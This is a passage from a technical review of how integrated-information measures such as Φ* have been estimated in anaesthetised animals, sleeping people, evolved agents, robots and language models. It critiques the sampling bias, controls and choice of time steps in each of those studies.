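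Haun and colleagues calculated Φ* for sets of four neighbouring channels and for every group of two or three channels within each set. They called the resulting 11 values per set a Φ*-pattern. They used the Gaussian formula with lags of 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 milliseconds. For each group, they searched every partition for the smallest loss after dividing by entropy. Oizumi and colleagues had warned against dividing by entropy for continuous signals.

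They then checked whether trials with the same experience had similar patterns. Φ*-patterns matched experience better than patterns of I or entropy (p < 0.001 for each comparison), while I and entropy did not differ from each other. The advantage also appeared when the physical image was identical on every trial, in all three patients with enough such trials. In one patient, a group of three channels over the right fusiform gyrus, an area involved in recognising faces, tended to have a higher Φ* in all three tasks when the patient saw a face.

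At most electrode locations, the patterns predicted experience no better than chance. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, few locations scored above 0.6, the threshold Haun and colleagues set for an accurate match. The statistical test also treated 22 combinations of patient, task and electrode array as independent, although they came from only six people.

For the main comparison, the researchers chose the channels and the lag at which Φ* rose most after the picture appeared, and they acknowledge that this may favour Φ*. When they chose channels by I or entropy instead, Φ* still did best, though it was less accurate.

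This is the clearest case of Φ* doing better than simpler quantities, but the comparison was limited. The value of I for a group of channels is close to the sum of the values for its single channels, so the 11 numbers in an I-pattern are largely redundant. Haun and colleagues also chose not to train a classifier, because they wanted to know whether the patterns themselves resemble experience. A classifier given I for single channels as well as for groups could subtract one from the other and recover something close to ΦE. Time-lagged correlations between channels would have been another natural comparison, since they also isolate what passes between channels.

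The patients were conscious in every trial, so the experiment concerns the contents of consciousness, not its level. Haun and colleagues do not consider it a direct test of IIT, partly because they did not look for the much larger complex that a local pattern must be part of, according to the theory.

### Φ* under anaesthesia

The most favourable result on the level of consciousness comes from macaques. In *Consciousness Depends on Integration between Parietal Cortex, Striatum, and Thalamus*, Afrasiabi, Redinbaugh and colleagues (2021) recorded from the cortex, striatum and thalamus while the monkeys were awake, asleep or anaesthetised. Φ* tracked the changes in consciousness more reliably than measures of complexity. The experiment also included monkeys roused by electrical stimulation of the thalamus while they were still receiving the anaesthetic. This is a valuable control because anaesthetics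 have non-specific effects that make results obtained with them hard to interpret, as Redinbaugh, Afrasiabi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Thalamic deep brain stimulation paradigm to reduce consciousness*.

The results in rats were different. In *Exploring effects of anesthesia on complexity, differentiation, and integrated information*, Nilsen, Arena and Storm (2024) recorded from screws in the skull that touched the membrane around the brain. They used 14 channels and 80 four-second stretches of recording for each animal and condition. They calculated Φ* with the Gaussian formula, found partitions with Queyranne's algorithm, and searched for the most integrated subset. They don't give a lag in their methods section, so their values are hard to compare with the monkey's.

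They compared Φ* with two measures of complexity. Lempel–Ziv complexity is high when a signal contains many different patterns and is therefore hard to compress. To calculate the perturbational complexity index (PCI), researchers stimulate the cortex with a brief pulse and measure how complex the response is. In several studies of people, PCI has separated conscious from unconscious states with nearly perfect accuracy.

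The table gives the average for the awake rats, then the average for the same rats under each drug. Each comparison included six to nine rats.

| Measure | Propofol | Sevoflurane | Ketamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI | 42.3 → 6.6 | 34.7 → 9.0 | 42.1 → 22.9 |
| Lempel–Ziv complexity | 0.50 → 0.40 | 0.48 → 0.41 | 0.49 → 0.47 |
| ΦG | 0.027 → 0.063 | 0.028 → 0.048 | 0.027 → 0.038 |
| Φ* | 0.940 → 1.118 | 1.016 → 1.088 | 0.963 → 0.981 |

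Contrary to IIT's prediction, Φ* rose by 19% under propofol and 7% under sevoflurane. Neither change was statistically significant, but with so few animals, the study could easily have missed a real change of that size. ΦG rose significantly under all three drugs. The third, ketamine, is a weaker test of the theory because people often report vivid dreams after it, so they may have been conscious.

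Both complexity measures did better than Φ* here. The fall in Lempel–Ziv complexity also agrees with human data. *Complexity of Multi-Dimensional Spontaneous EEG Decreases during Propofol Induced General Anaesthesia* (Schartner, Seth, Barrett and colleagues, 2015) had reported lower complexity under propofol. The mean correlation between channels would not have helped in the rats, because it barely changed under any drug. With propofol, for example, it moved from 0.423 to 0.427.

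Nilsen and colleagues suggest that the thalamus may keep driving many areas of cortex at once under anaesthesia, which would make those areas look integrated even if the connections between them had weakened. They did not record from the thalamus, so its influence would be hidden. The macaque experiment did record from the thalamus, which might explain why its results differed, but it also used different animals and electrodes.

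Propofol also shifted the rats' brain activity strongly towards slow rhythms. Slow signals are easier to predict, which tends to raise I. Φ* could have risen with I, as it may have in the random networks of Mediano and colleagues.

### A human scan that failed its control

Nemirovsky, Popiel and colleagues (2023), in *An implementation of integrated information theory in resting-state fMRI*, scanned 17 volunteers before, during and after sedation with propofol. They studied 11 networks of brain regions whose activity tends to rise and fall together, and represented each network by five regions. They coded each region as 1 when its activity was above its average and 0 when it was below, and joined the recordings of different people end to end. They then calculated Φ* for each of the ten ways to divide five regions into groups of two and three, and took the lowest value. Each image took two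 seconds, so the lag could not be shorter than two seconds.

Of the four measures in the study, Φ* changed least with sedation. It fell and recovered with awareness in only two networks, both in the cingulate cortex, while the average correlation between regions did so in ten of the eleven. Φ* added little to what correlation had already shown, but Nemirovsky and colleagues do not conclude that correlation is the better measure of consciousness, because such a widespread change may reflect a general effect of the drug on the body. Heart rate and breathing are known to affect correlations in these scans.

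Their control casts doubt on the Φ* values. They shuffled the time points of each recording, which should destroy any relation between past and present, but Φ* did not drop significantly. They suggest this is because shuffling changes the order of the states but not which states occur. That would explain why an ordinary correlation stays the same, but time-lagged mutual information (I) depends on order. After shuffling, I should be close to zero, and so should Φ*, which cannot exceed I.

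Sampling error is one possible explanation. Seventeen recordings of 245 images give 4,165 time points. With that many, the bias formula used earlier gives an apparent Φ* of about 0.16 bits for five binary elements with no integration. Either the real Φ* was too small to distinguish from this error, or something went wrong in the calculation. In both cases, the scans are poor evidence for or against a link between Φ* and sedation.

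The significance tests were also too lenient. The researchers got 17 values for each condition by leaving out a different volunteer each time, so any two values shared 15 of their 16 people and varied far less than independent measurements would. To correct for this, they multiplied the spread by √17, but for a simple average that would recover only about a quarter of the true spread between people.

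### ΦH in human EEG

In *Estimating the Integrated Information Measure Phi from High-Density Electroencephalography*, Kim, Hudetz and colleagues (2018) used scalp electrodes to record 19 volunteers. Ten received ketamine, and nine received propofol followed by isoflurane. The researchers call their measure ΦAR, but their published formula subtracts conditional entropies, so in this report's terms it is ΦH calculated by regression. Readers could easily mistake the results for evidence about ΦE.

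Kim and colleagues could not feasibly find the minimum bipartition of all 96 usable channels, so they drew 600 random sets of eight, found it for each set, and averaged the results. As a control, they subtracted the values computed from shuffled data.

After the volunteers stopped responding, ΦH fell in the alpha band (8–13 cycles per second) of their brain waves but rose in the delta, theta and gamma bands. Very deep anaesthesia produces bursts of activity separated by near silence. During the silences ΦH was close to zero in every band, as the theory would predict, but almost any measure of brain activity would also be close to zero then. During the bursts, ΦH in the alpha band was about as high as in wakefulness.

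ΦH could not distinguish all the states on its own. Kim and colleagues could tell them apart only by combining ΦH with the strength of the connections between channels and with maps of where on the scalp both were highest. They also found that ΦH tended to rise and fall with brain-wave power and connectivity, so there is little reason to think it measured something those simpler quantities had missed. ΦH also responds to correlated noise, and scalp electrodes pick up overlapping sources.

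### ΦR across four species

The broadest evidence that integration falls under anaesthesia comes from Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown*. They used fMRI in 15 people, 5 macaques, 4 marmosets and 43 mice, with various anaesthetics. They calculated ΦR, the corrected version of ΦE, for every pair of brain regions, treating each region as one part, and averaged the values over all pairs.

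ΦR fell in all four species and under every drug, except when mice received medetomidine with isoflurane. It rose again when the people recovered from sevoflurane and when stimulation of the central thalamus woke macaques that were still receiving an anaesthetic. A side effect of a single drug is unlikely to explain all of these changes.

But measuring only pairs of regions limits what can be concluded about integration in the brain as a whole. If one region responded only to whether two others matched, as in the earlier example with a hidden coin toss, no pair would show any integrated information. An average over pairs also resembles average correlation, which tracked sedation in nearly every network of the propofol study. Comparing the two in the same scans would show how much ΦR adds beyond correlation.

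*A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* applied a stricter standard to individual regions. A region that supports consciousness should lose integration however consciousness is lost, and regain it on recovery. The study therefore combined scans of 15 volunteers before, during and after propofol with scans of 22 patients with chronic disorders of consciousness. Requiring the same change in both groups helps to exclude effects of the drug alone. The study used ΦE and one alternative measure, and reported a core of regions that supports consciousness.

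### Flies and sleepers

*Integrated information structure collapses with anesthetic loss of conscious arousal* reports that integration fell in fruit flies under anesthesia. The study used IIT's own φ, calculated separately for each mechanism, here a group of one to four recording channels. Among groups of two or more, larger groups had a higher φ. But single channels had by far the highest values, even though they have no smaller parts to integrate. Φ* would leave out single channels, so it might not have fallen in the same way.

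The evidence from sleep is less robust. In *Exploring complex and integrated information during sleep*, Keiichi Onoda and Hiroyuki Akama analysed fMRI from 33 volunteers who were falling asleep in the scanner. They grouped the sessions by whether the volunteer was mostly awake (79 sessions), mostly in the lightest stage of sleep (64), or mostly in the next stage, N2 (46). They calculated ΦG and time-lagged mutual information within the regions they had identified as the complex in a separate group of people.

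With the original images, taken every 2.13 seconds, neither ΦG nor mutual information differed between the groups. After the researchers tripled the sampling rate by interpolation to match the other dataset, ΦG was 0.65 lower in N2 than in wakefulness (95% interval 0.18 to 1.14), but mutual information still did not differ.

Taken at face value, this result is what IIT predicts, and a measure of integration detected something that the measure *I* did not. But two of every three time points in that analysis were interpolated, which adds no new observations and makes each point depend on its neighbours. ΦG also fell by about as much outside the complex (0.70) as inside it. Onoda and Akama say confirming the result will require scans recorded at the faster rate.

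## What has been measured in artificial neural networks and other artificial systems?

Researchers have published hardly any values of Φ* for artificial systems, although these should be easier to measure than brains. They have calculated it for small networks they built to test the measure, such as the binary networks of Nilsen and colleagues. Nobody seems to have calculated it for a modern recurrent network or for a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Several studies of artificial systems report a "phi", but it is nearly always a different measure.

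| System | Measure | What the variables record | Lag | Partition | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software of the Sophia robot | Unclear | Attention to concepts (3 signals) | Not reported | Minimum | None reported |
| Four-person work groups | ΦE | Who is talking or posting | 2 seconds, or one message | Minimum bipartition | None for simpler measures |
| Wikipedia editors | ΦAR | Who makes each edit | One edit | Atomic | Numbers of editors and edits |
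| Computers on the internet | ΦAR | Which of 100 machines are sending | 100 milliseconds | Atomic | Other ways of choosing machines |
| 256 coupled oscillators | ΦE, later ΦR | Which of 8 groups are in step | Several | Minimum bipartition | Shuffling, added errors |
| Evolved game-playing agents | Φ of IIT 3.0 | All the units | One step | Minimum one-way cut | Agents matched for skill |
| Evolved light-sensing robots | Φ of IIT 3.0 | 4 hidden units | One step | Minimum | None for variety of activity |
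| Text inside language models | Φ of IIT 3.0 and 4.0 | 4 combined signals | One token | Minimum | Shuffling, a simpler summary |

### The Sophia robot

Sophia is a humanoid robot that can hold a conversation. In 2018 its developers ran it on OpenCog, a program that stores knowledge as a network of concepts and links. OpenCog gives each item an attention value, which rises when the item is useful for the program's current goals. *Using Tononi Phi to Measure Consciousness of a Cognitive System*, by Iklé, Goertzel and colleagues, estimated Φ from how these values changed over time.

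In the first experiment, OpenCog ran without the robot and read short documents about insects and then about poisons. The Φ estimate covered three concepts, "insect", "poison" and "insecticide", and jumped when "insecticide" first became important. In the second experiment, Sophia guided a person through part of a meditation session. Thousands of items received attention, which was too many for the calculation, so the researchers used independent component analysis to reduce them to three signals. This method looks for a few underlying signals that are as independent of one another as possible and can be mixed to reproduce the data. Φ was higher while Sophia was talking and lower while it watched the person meditate.

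It is hard to tell which Φ Iklé and colleagues calculated. They write that they chose the Φ of IIT 3.0 over Φ*, but they based their program on the *Practical PHI Toolbox*, which calculates Φ* and geometric integrated information. They also used Queyranne's algorithm to find the partition, although three signals have only three bipartitions.

Activity alone could explain both results, whichever measure was used. A signal that stays constant carries no information, so Φ can rise just because a third signal has started to vary, as the one for "insecticide" did. More attention values probably also change during conversation than during silence. Shifting one signal in time relative to the others would have shown how much of the rise remained without interaction. The researchers call their comparison qualitative and preliminary, which seems right.

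### Groups of people and computers

Engel and Malone (2017), in *Integrated Information as a Metric for Group Interaction*, used Barrett and Seth's measures and named them correctly. In their first study, 68 groups of four people did puzzles, memory tests and brainstorming together. Each group received a score for collective intelligence, the group equivalent of IQ. Some groups talked face to face, while others could only send text messages.

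For the groups that talked, the variables recorded who was speaking in each fifth of a second. Engel and Malone chose a lag of two seconds because the average ΦE peaked there. For the groups that typed, each message was one time step. ΦE correlated with collective intelligence at 0.40 in the first condition (p = 0.047) and 0.35 in the second (p = 0.035). With both conditions combined, the correlation was 0.37, so ΦE accounted for about 14% of the variation in the scores.

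The result for the typed messages does not mean what it appears to mean. Exactly one person is active at each step, so anyone who knows whether each of three members posted also knows whether the fourth did. Cutting off one member therefore leaves the other three with all the information of the whole group, and the formula gives

ΦE = I − I(one member) − I = −I(one member)

This can't be positive, and neither can ΦE for the group, because the search picks the cut with the lowest value. If four people post at random, ΦE is 0. If they still choose at random but nobody ever posts twice in a row, ΦE falls to −0.123 bits, although the group is now more coordinated. If the researchers used the formula they published, a "high" ΦE in these groups means only that each person's posting does little to predict whether that person will post next.

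The second study looked at the editors of 999 important Wikipedia articles in the weeks before an article's quality rating changed. Because an article could have several hundred editors, Engel and Malone switched to ΦAR and treated each editor as a separate part. ΦAR tended to be higher for better articles, but the rank correlations were only 0.07 to 0.13, depending on the length of the period. After they allowed for the numbers of editors and edits, two of the four higher ratings still differed significantly from the lowest, but the top rating did not.

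The third study used one-minute samples of traffic on an internet backbone, taken about every six months for six years. The variables recorded which of 100 machines were sending data in each tenth of a second. ΦAR rose over the years for three of the four methods used to choose the machines. It did not rise significantly when the machines were chosen entirely at random, though such machines may rarely communicate with each other.

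Both studies had numerical problems. The calculation gave no value, or one the researchers considered impossible, in 19.5% of the Wikipedia cases and 67% of the internet cases. They then removed the 5% of editors or machines whose activity varied least and recalculated, repeating this as often as necessary. They counted every value below zero as impossible, but ΦAR is legitimately negative when parts duplicate each other, so their procedure removed real results along with errors.

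In the Wikipedia data, each edit has one editor, so each editor's state can be worked out from the others', and the determinant of the covariance matrix is exactly zero. The formula then divides zero by zero. Rounding errors may still make a computer return a number, so some of the values that looked valid may be meaningless.

The internet data samples were very short. One minute contains only 600 steps, and by the bias formula for covariances, 100 unrelated machines would appear to have a ΦAR of about 8 nats, or 6.7 nats with ten of them removed. If fewer machines had to be removed in later years, ΦAR could have risen without any change in how the machines interacted. Engel and Malone did not compare their values with shuffled data. They say that simpler measures might have predicted performance equally well, and that they assumed stationarity without testing it.

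### Coupled oscillators

An oscillator repeats a cycle, as a pendulum or a flashing firefly does, and oscillators that influence one another can fall into step. In *Integrated Information and Metastability in Systems of Coupled Oscillators*, Mediano, Farah and Shanahan (2016) simulated 256 oscillators in eight groups of 32. Each oscillator influenced all the others in its group and about one in 32 of the rest. By adjusting a delay in this influence, they could make the groups stay in step, stay out of step, or keep moving between the two.

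The researchers recorded a 1 for each group whose synchrony was above 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a 0 for the others. This gave eight binary variables, few enough to calculate ΦE by counting states and testing every bipartition. Across 1,500 simulations of five million steps, ΦE peaked in the narrow range between order and disorder.

The position of the peak is not surprising, because the eight variables hardly change when all groups stay in step or all stay out of step, which leaves little information to integrate. Entropy, which does not depend on the order of the time points, peaked at the same point, but the peak in ΦE was narrower. When the researchers shuffled the time points, ΦE fell to zero and entropy stayed the same, so ΦE was measuring something about the order of events that entropy does not measure.

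ΦE was negative at short lags, where each group's state mostly predicts its own future state, and rose at longer lags as the total information fell. Both measures then levelled off above zero. Mediano and colleagues attribute this plateau to the system being deterministic, since anyone who knew every oscillator's exact position could work out the whole past. However, the eight variables leave out nearly all of that detail, and such a summary of a deterministic system can contain no information about its past. Regular repetition could also produce the plateau. So could sampling error, because successive states in these simulations were far from independent.

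ΦE was also sensitive to recording errors. Changing each recorded value with a probability of 5%, an error rate common in real recordings, reduced ΦE by about 70%, even though the oscillators' behavior was unchanged.

In a later version, *Integrated Information as a Common Signature of Dynamical and Information-Processing Complexity* (2021), Mediano, Rosas and colleagues replaced ΦE with ΦR, which also peaked in the transition between order and disorder. They found that ΦR characterised the cellular automata (grids of cells that follow a simple local rule) in which stable moving patterns carry out computation. They present integrated information as a way to study complex systems in general, without the claims about consciousness. Neither study calculated Φ*, although data with eight binary variables and millions of time steps would suit it well.

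### Agents that evolved to play a game

In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) calculated the exact Φ of IIT 3.0 for simulated agents with two sensors, two motors and up to four hidden units. The agents moved left or right to catch some falling blocks and avoid others, depending on their width. In each of 60,000 generations, a program selected the best of 100 agents and mutated their wiring. The researchers repeated this process 50 times for each of four tasks.

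| Blocks to catch / avoid | Memory required | Average final score | Correlation of Φ with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 3 | Least | 94.2% | 0.11 |
| 1 / 2 | More | 94.0% | 0.21 |
| 1 and 4 / 2 and 3 | More | 82.9% | 0.27 |
| 3 and 6 / 4 and 5 | Most | 79.5% | 0.50 |

In the first task, an agent can recognise the wider block at once, because only that block activates both sensors together. In the last task, it must combine observations from at least three time steps. Agents evolved higher Φ in tasks that needed more memory. This difference was clearest among agents with similar scores, so Φ did not merely reflect how well they played.

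Seven of the 13 lines with a perfect score in the first task had a Φ of zero, so that task did not require integration. Their units stored information by feeding back to themselves, which does not count as integration. In the hardest task, all eight lines that scored above 90% had a positive Φ. This was partly because the networks were limited to four hidden units. A larger network could store past observations in a one-way chain, with no feedback between units. The study therefore shows that integration can provide memory using few units, but not that difficult tasks require it.

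### Robots whose Φ fell as they improved

Pae and Krichmar (2025), in *Integrated Information in Genetically Evolved Braitenberg Vehicles*, found the opposite trend. A Braitenberg vehicle is a simple imaginary robot whose light sensors drive its wheels, so it heads towards or away from a lamp. The researchers evolved simulated robots to imitate four types of vehicle, with five runs of 1,000 generations for each type. Each robot had four hidden units, all connected to one another.

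They recorded the hidden units for 1,000 time points, coded each as 1 above its median and 0 below, and counted the transitions between the 16 possible states. They then used *PyPhi* to calculate the IIT 3.0 Φ of the best 25 robots in selected generations from these counts. Average Φ fell over the generations in all four types, while the robots followed the intended paths more and more closely.

The two studies agree more than their trends suggest. The original vehicles have no hidden units, because their sensors connect directly to their motors. Evolution therefore selected for behaviour that needs no memory, and the integration in the early random networks was not useful. In the block-catching game, memory was useful, and Φ rose.

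However, the fall in Φ may partly come from the method. Some robots did not visit all 16 states, so their transition tables had gaps, which the researchers had to fill by assuming an outside influence. As behaviour became more stereotyped in later generations, the robots probably visited fewer states, leaving more gaps. The paper also describes dividing each count by 1,000, the number of time points, but a transition probability requires dividing by the number of times the system was in the starting state. If the program followed that description, the tables were wrong for every generation.

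### How far exact Φ can differ from Φ*

Calculations on small networks show why a published Φ is not a rough guide to Φ*. One study compared two networks of four noisy units whose outputs depend in the same way on their inputs. One network has feedback and a φ of 0.28 bits, while the other is a chain in which influence runs one way, and its φ is 0. The study included a proof that every recurrent network has a one-way counterpart like this for any chosen delay between input and output. Observing only their behaviour can never distinguish the two networks, but recording a single internal unit can do so with odds of 20 to one after about 17 trials. Φ* would also require internal recordings, but it counts one-way influence, so the chain's lack of feedback would not by itself make its Φ* zero.

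The scales also differ, because the Φ of IIT 4.0 can be extremely large. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) shows two networks of six binary units, one with a Φ of 0.48 and the other with a Φ of 11,452. Φ* can't exceed 6 bits for either network, the most information six binary units can hold.

Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, proved that Φ can be made arbitrarily large. The proof uses a ring in which each unit fires if an odd number of units among itself and its next two neighbours have just fired. When the ring has 20 units and all are firing, Φ is more than 26 million. But because three is an odd number, all the units keep firing unless disturbed, so a recording of the ring has a Φ* of 0. Even if an investigator started the ring equally often from every possible state, Φ* would be only 20 bits with each unit treated as its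 own part.

### Training studies that used stand-ins

Training a network may change how integrated it is. *Task Optimization Drives Statistical Decorrelation* measured total correlation in small feed-forward and recurrent networks as they learned tasks such as XOR, in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Total correlation is the sum of the units' separate entropies minus the entropy of all the units together. It fell as accuracy improved in both kinds of network, but was higher throughout in the recurrent ones.

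The study states that total correlation is not Φ. Total correlation compares units at a single moment, so it does not measure how the past affects the present. It equals the amount by which ΦH exceeds ΦE when every unit is its own part. Total correlation can fall while Φ* rises, as happens in the earlier two-element model when the noise becomes less correlated.

He and colleagues examined 30 recurrent networks trained to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All were 100% accurate, but the smallest set that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. They made similar measurements in language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. These results concern which components carry particular information, and the researchers did not calculate φ for any of the trained networks.

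*Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction* (2025) introduces a "PHi loss" for transformers and recurrent networks. It measures how much information appears in a network's hidden states that the network could not already predict. Although its name resembles Φ, PHi loss does not measure integration because it uses no partition.

### Φ from the text inside language models

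Li (2025), in *Can "Consciousness" Be Observed from Large Language Model (LLM) Internal States?*, calculated IIT's Φ from the internal states of four open language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Li gave the models answers that people had written in tests of understanding other people's thoughts, without having the models generate any text. Better answers produced no statistically reliable increase in Φ, although Li reports some unexplained patterns in the shuffled controls.

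The calculation is several steps removed from the models' own activity. A layer in one of these models represents each token by 4,096 or 8,192 numbers. Li replaced the numbers for each token of the answer with a weighted average of those for the question, then reduced the result to four signals by principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations that vary most. Li converted each signal to 1 where it was above its mean and 0 where it was below, treating each token as one time step. Many answers were too short, so other language models wrote additional versions. Li then searched for the amount of text, from about 50 to 1,000 tokens, that best fitted the assumptions of IIT.

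Fifty tokens give only 49 transitions to fill a table with 256 cells. Even with plentiful data, small errors in the table can cause large errors in the result. In tests by He and colleagues, fitted models predicted the transitions of small networks almost perfectly, but 1% of them gave a φ that was wrong by more than 20%.

Reducing thousands of variables to a few is hard to avoid, because bringing the bias of Φ* down to 0.01 bits for 4,096 variables would take about 1.2 billion independent samples with the Gaussian formula. But the reduction can remove the integrated information it is supposed to help measure. In the model of two elements that feed each other, for example, principal component analysis replaces the elements with their sum and their difference. The sum depends only on its own past, and the difference is pure noise, so Φ* falls to zero.

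Akbari, Sameti and colleagues (2026), in *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs*, tried to use Φ as a training goal. They treated tokens as time steps and reduced each token to a few binary units, but could calculate Φ for at most three units. Training on Φ brought limited benefits, so they switched to "intrinsic information", a component of IIT that is high when each state reliably leads to one particular state and comes from one particular state. Calculating it does not involve partitioning the system, so it does not measure integration.

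Training shortened the model's answers to a set of difficult science questions by an average of 31%, from 5,753 to 3,988 tokens, and raised its accuracy from 17% to 23%. Training the same model on accuracy alone raised accuracy to 40%, with answers averaging 5,172 tokens.

Sampling error may explain some of the shortening. A state that occurs once in an answer has one recorded successor, so its transition looks perfectly reliable, and short answers contain more such states. In early trials where Akbari and colleagues made a separate table for each answer, which leaves the least data per table, length fell by about 60%. Length also fell more with five units than with four, as expected if sparse tables were responsible. Comparing tables of the same size made from equal amounts of text would test this explanation.

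### What counts as time in a language model?

Both studies treated each token as a time step, as Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues did for attention heads. For each token, a transformer carries a list of numbers up through its layers. Each layer updates this list using the lists that the layer below produced for the current token and all earlier ones. A layer's output for one token therefore never feeds directly into the same layer's output for the next token. Information passes from lower layers to higher ones, or through the generated text when the model reads the token it has just written.

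Li recorded one layer at a time and supplied the text in advance, which removed the second route. None of the recorded states could have caused the next. Any relation between them came from the lower layers and the human writer's choice of words, which act as hidden drivers. In the study by Akbari and colleagues, the model wrote its own text, so one token's state could affect the next by influencing which token the model chose.

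One alternative is to treat each layer as a time step. The units differ from layer to layer, but every layer's list has the same length, so each position in the list can serve as an element with its own past. Other options are to define the state to include everything the model has stored about earlier tokens, or to treat each complete run as a time step.

Suppose a list has two positions, and each new token sets both to independent coin tosses. In one model, the next layer swaps the two values. In another, it keeps the first value and fills the second position with the first value from the previous token. With each position as its own part, Φ* in bits is:

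| What counts as a step | Layer that swaps values | Layer that copies from the previous token |
|---|---|---|
| From one layer to the next, for the same token | 2 | 0 |
| From one token to the next, in the same layer | 0 | 1 |
| From one token to the next, including everything stored | 0 | 0 |
| From one run to the next | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows rank the models in opposite orders. Measuring from one layer to the next detects the swap, because each position's new value comes from the other position, but misses the copying, because the copied value comes from a different token. Measuring from one token to the next detects the copying but misses the swap.

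If the state includes everything stored, Φ* is zero for any model that keeps a complete record. Each part's present state then contains its own past state, so the decoder can identify the past perfectly without considering how the parts interact. Φ* is also zero across separate runs, because they do not affect each other.

*Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) considers which part of LaMDA, a Google language model, might qualify as an integrated system under IIT. It rejects the whole generation process because the model's blocks exchange too little information, and it rejects a single block because information passes through it in only one direction. It bases this conclusion on the model's design and reports no measurements. Φ* can be positive in both cases, as the table shows for a single layer, so the argument does not predict the value of Φ*.

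Runs can serve as samples, though not as time steps. An investigator can run a model on thousands of different prompts and compare, for example, the tenth token with the eleventh in every run. The result applies to that point in the text, so it does not matter if the model behaves differently at the beginning of an answer than at the end.

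## Can a phi-star value tell us whether a system is conscious?

Anyone who concludes from a high Φ* that a system is conscious relies on five claims:

1. Consciousness is integrated information, or at least rises and falls with it.
2. The 2008 Φ measures integrated information correctly.
3. Φ* is a good approximation of that Φ.
4. The estimate of Φ* is accurate.
5. The recorded variables are the ones that matter for consciousness.

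The conclusion depends on all five claims. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all five together about a 33% chance. The accuracy claim is the easiest to establish, because an investigator with plenty of data from a few elements can calculate Φ* almost exactly, but better data would not establish the other four.

### Does consciousness track integrated information?

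Barrett and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak form of IIT. In the strong form, experience in any physical system is identical to a structure that the theory's mathematics describes. In the weak form, measures of information merely correlate with aspects of consciousness in particular circumstances, such as when a brain is under anaesthesia. Judging whether a robot or a language model is conscious requires the strong form, since researchers have checked the correlation only in people and other animals.

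Most of the evidence supports at most the weak form. The perturbational complexity index separates conscious from unconscious people very well, but that result also fits rival theories, such as global neuronal workspace theory, which links consciousness to the broadcasting of information across the brain. The Cogitate consortium's large experiment tested IIT's predictions against those of the workspace theory, but it used no measure of integrated information. Barrett and colleagues add that the practical measures reflect at most two of the six properties that IIT attributes to every experience. Φ* concerns information and integration but leaves out, for example, the property that an experience has definite borders.

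Some sceptics reject the link between Φ and consciousness. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that a grid of simple logic gates can have an arbitrarily high Φ if it has enough gates, even if every gate is inactive. Barrett and colleagues concede that any consciousness in such a grid is counterintuitive, but reply that a high Φ does not by itself mean a rich consciousness. According to IIT, the inactive grid would have an unchanging experience of empty space, without even a sense of time. The grid's Φ* is zero because it never changes state. A sceptic might count that in favour of Φ*, but it would then support some theory other than IIT.

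### Capacity and process

The two measures give different results for the grid because IIT treats consciousness as a capacity. Its Φ depends on what a system could do from every possible state, while Φ* depends on what the system actually does. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) argue that a system's existence for itself cannot depend on an outside observer, so the calculation must weight all possible states equally and apply to the system's current state. Φ* uses observed frequencies and averages over states, so it departs from the theory on both counts.

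One of their examples is a network of five units with a Φ of 22.26 when a unit called E is active. If E is inactive but can still fire, Φ is somewhat lower. If E is *inactivated*, so that it can no longer fire, Φ drops to 3.35, although every unit is in the same state as in the inactive case. Φ* cannot reflect this difference, because a neuron that stays silent throughout a recording adds nothing to Φ*, whether or not it could have fired.

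The Intrepid consortium is testing whether experience changes when neurons that are already quiet lose the ability to fire. If it does, Φ* omits something that consciousness depends on. The experiment is hard to do cleanly because neurons are never completely silent.

Barrett and Seth defend the second reading, which they trace to William James's view of consciousness as a process. On this view, the level of consciousness stays constant through each stationary stretch of brain activity and changes when the statistics of the interactions change. They cite as evidence the characteristic electrical patterns of wakefulness and of absence seizures. They also suggest that the distinction between capacity and process blurs in long recordings, as a system visits more of its states. That seems only partly right. A neuron that fires in one time step out of twenty keeps that rate however long the recording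 lasts, so firing and silence never become equally frequent.

Barrett and Seth say that their results challenge the claim that consciousness *is* integrated information. A fundamental quantity like mass should not depend on conventions, but ΦE depends on the rule for comparing cuts of different sizes and on whether one describes two elements separately or by their sum and difference. Φ* has the same two problems. Barrett and Seth respond by treating integrated information as accounting for some aspects of consciousness, rather than as identical to it. This makes the measures easier to defend but weakens any inference about consciousness in machines, because a correlation found in brains may not hold elsewhere.

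### What IIT 3.0 and 4.0 changed

Φ* equals the 2008 Φ when the past is uniform, but IIT's proponents have replaced the 2008 Φ twice. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) introduced the first replacement, in version 3.0 of the theory. Oizumi and colleagues still built Φ* on the 2008 version because it is simpler and easier to calculate.

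| | Φ* | IIT 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the probabilities | Observation | Interventions that set every possible state |
| Weight of each state | Its frequency | Equal |
| What the value describes | An average over a recording | One current state |
| Cause and effect | Not separated | Separate, and the smaller one counts |
| What a cut removes | All influence between the parts | Influence in one direction or both |
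| Overlapping systems | Each can have its own value | Only the most integrated one is conscious |

Version 4.0 has two main quantities. System integrated information, φs, determines which sets of units are conscious, and Φ then gives the amount of consciousness. The calculation of φs starts from the current state s and the next state s′ that it most strongly specifies. The integrated effect information is

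φe = p(s′|s) log₂ [p(s′|s) / pθ(s′|s)]

where pθ is the probability of s′ after random noise replaces the connections in the cut θ. If the cut makes s′ more likely, φe counts as zero. A similar formula covers causes, and φs is the smaller of the two results at the weakest cut.

For two elements that copy each other with one error in ten, the most likely next state has a probability of 0.81. Cutting both connections lowers this to 0.25, so φe is 0.81 log₂ (0.81/0.25) = 1.374. Cutting only one connection ties with cutting both after the correction for size, and the rule for ties is to use the larger loss. The calculation for causes gives the same value, so φs is also 1.374. Φ* is 1.062 bits, which is fairly close to φs in this example.

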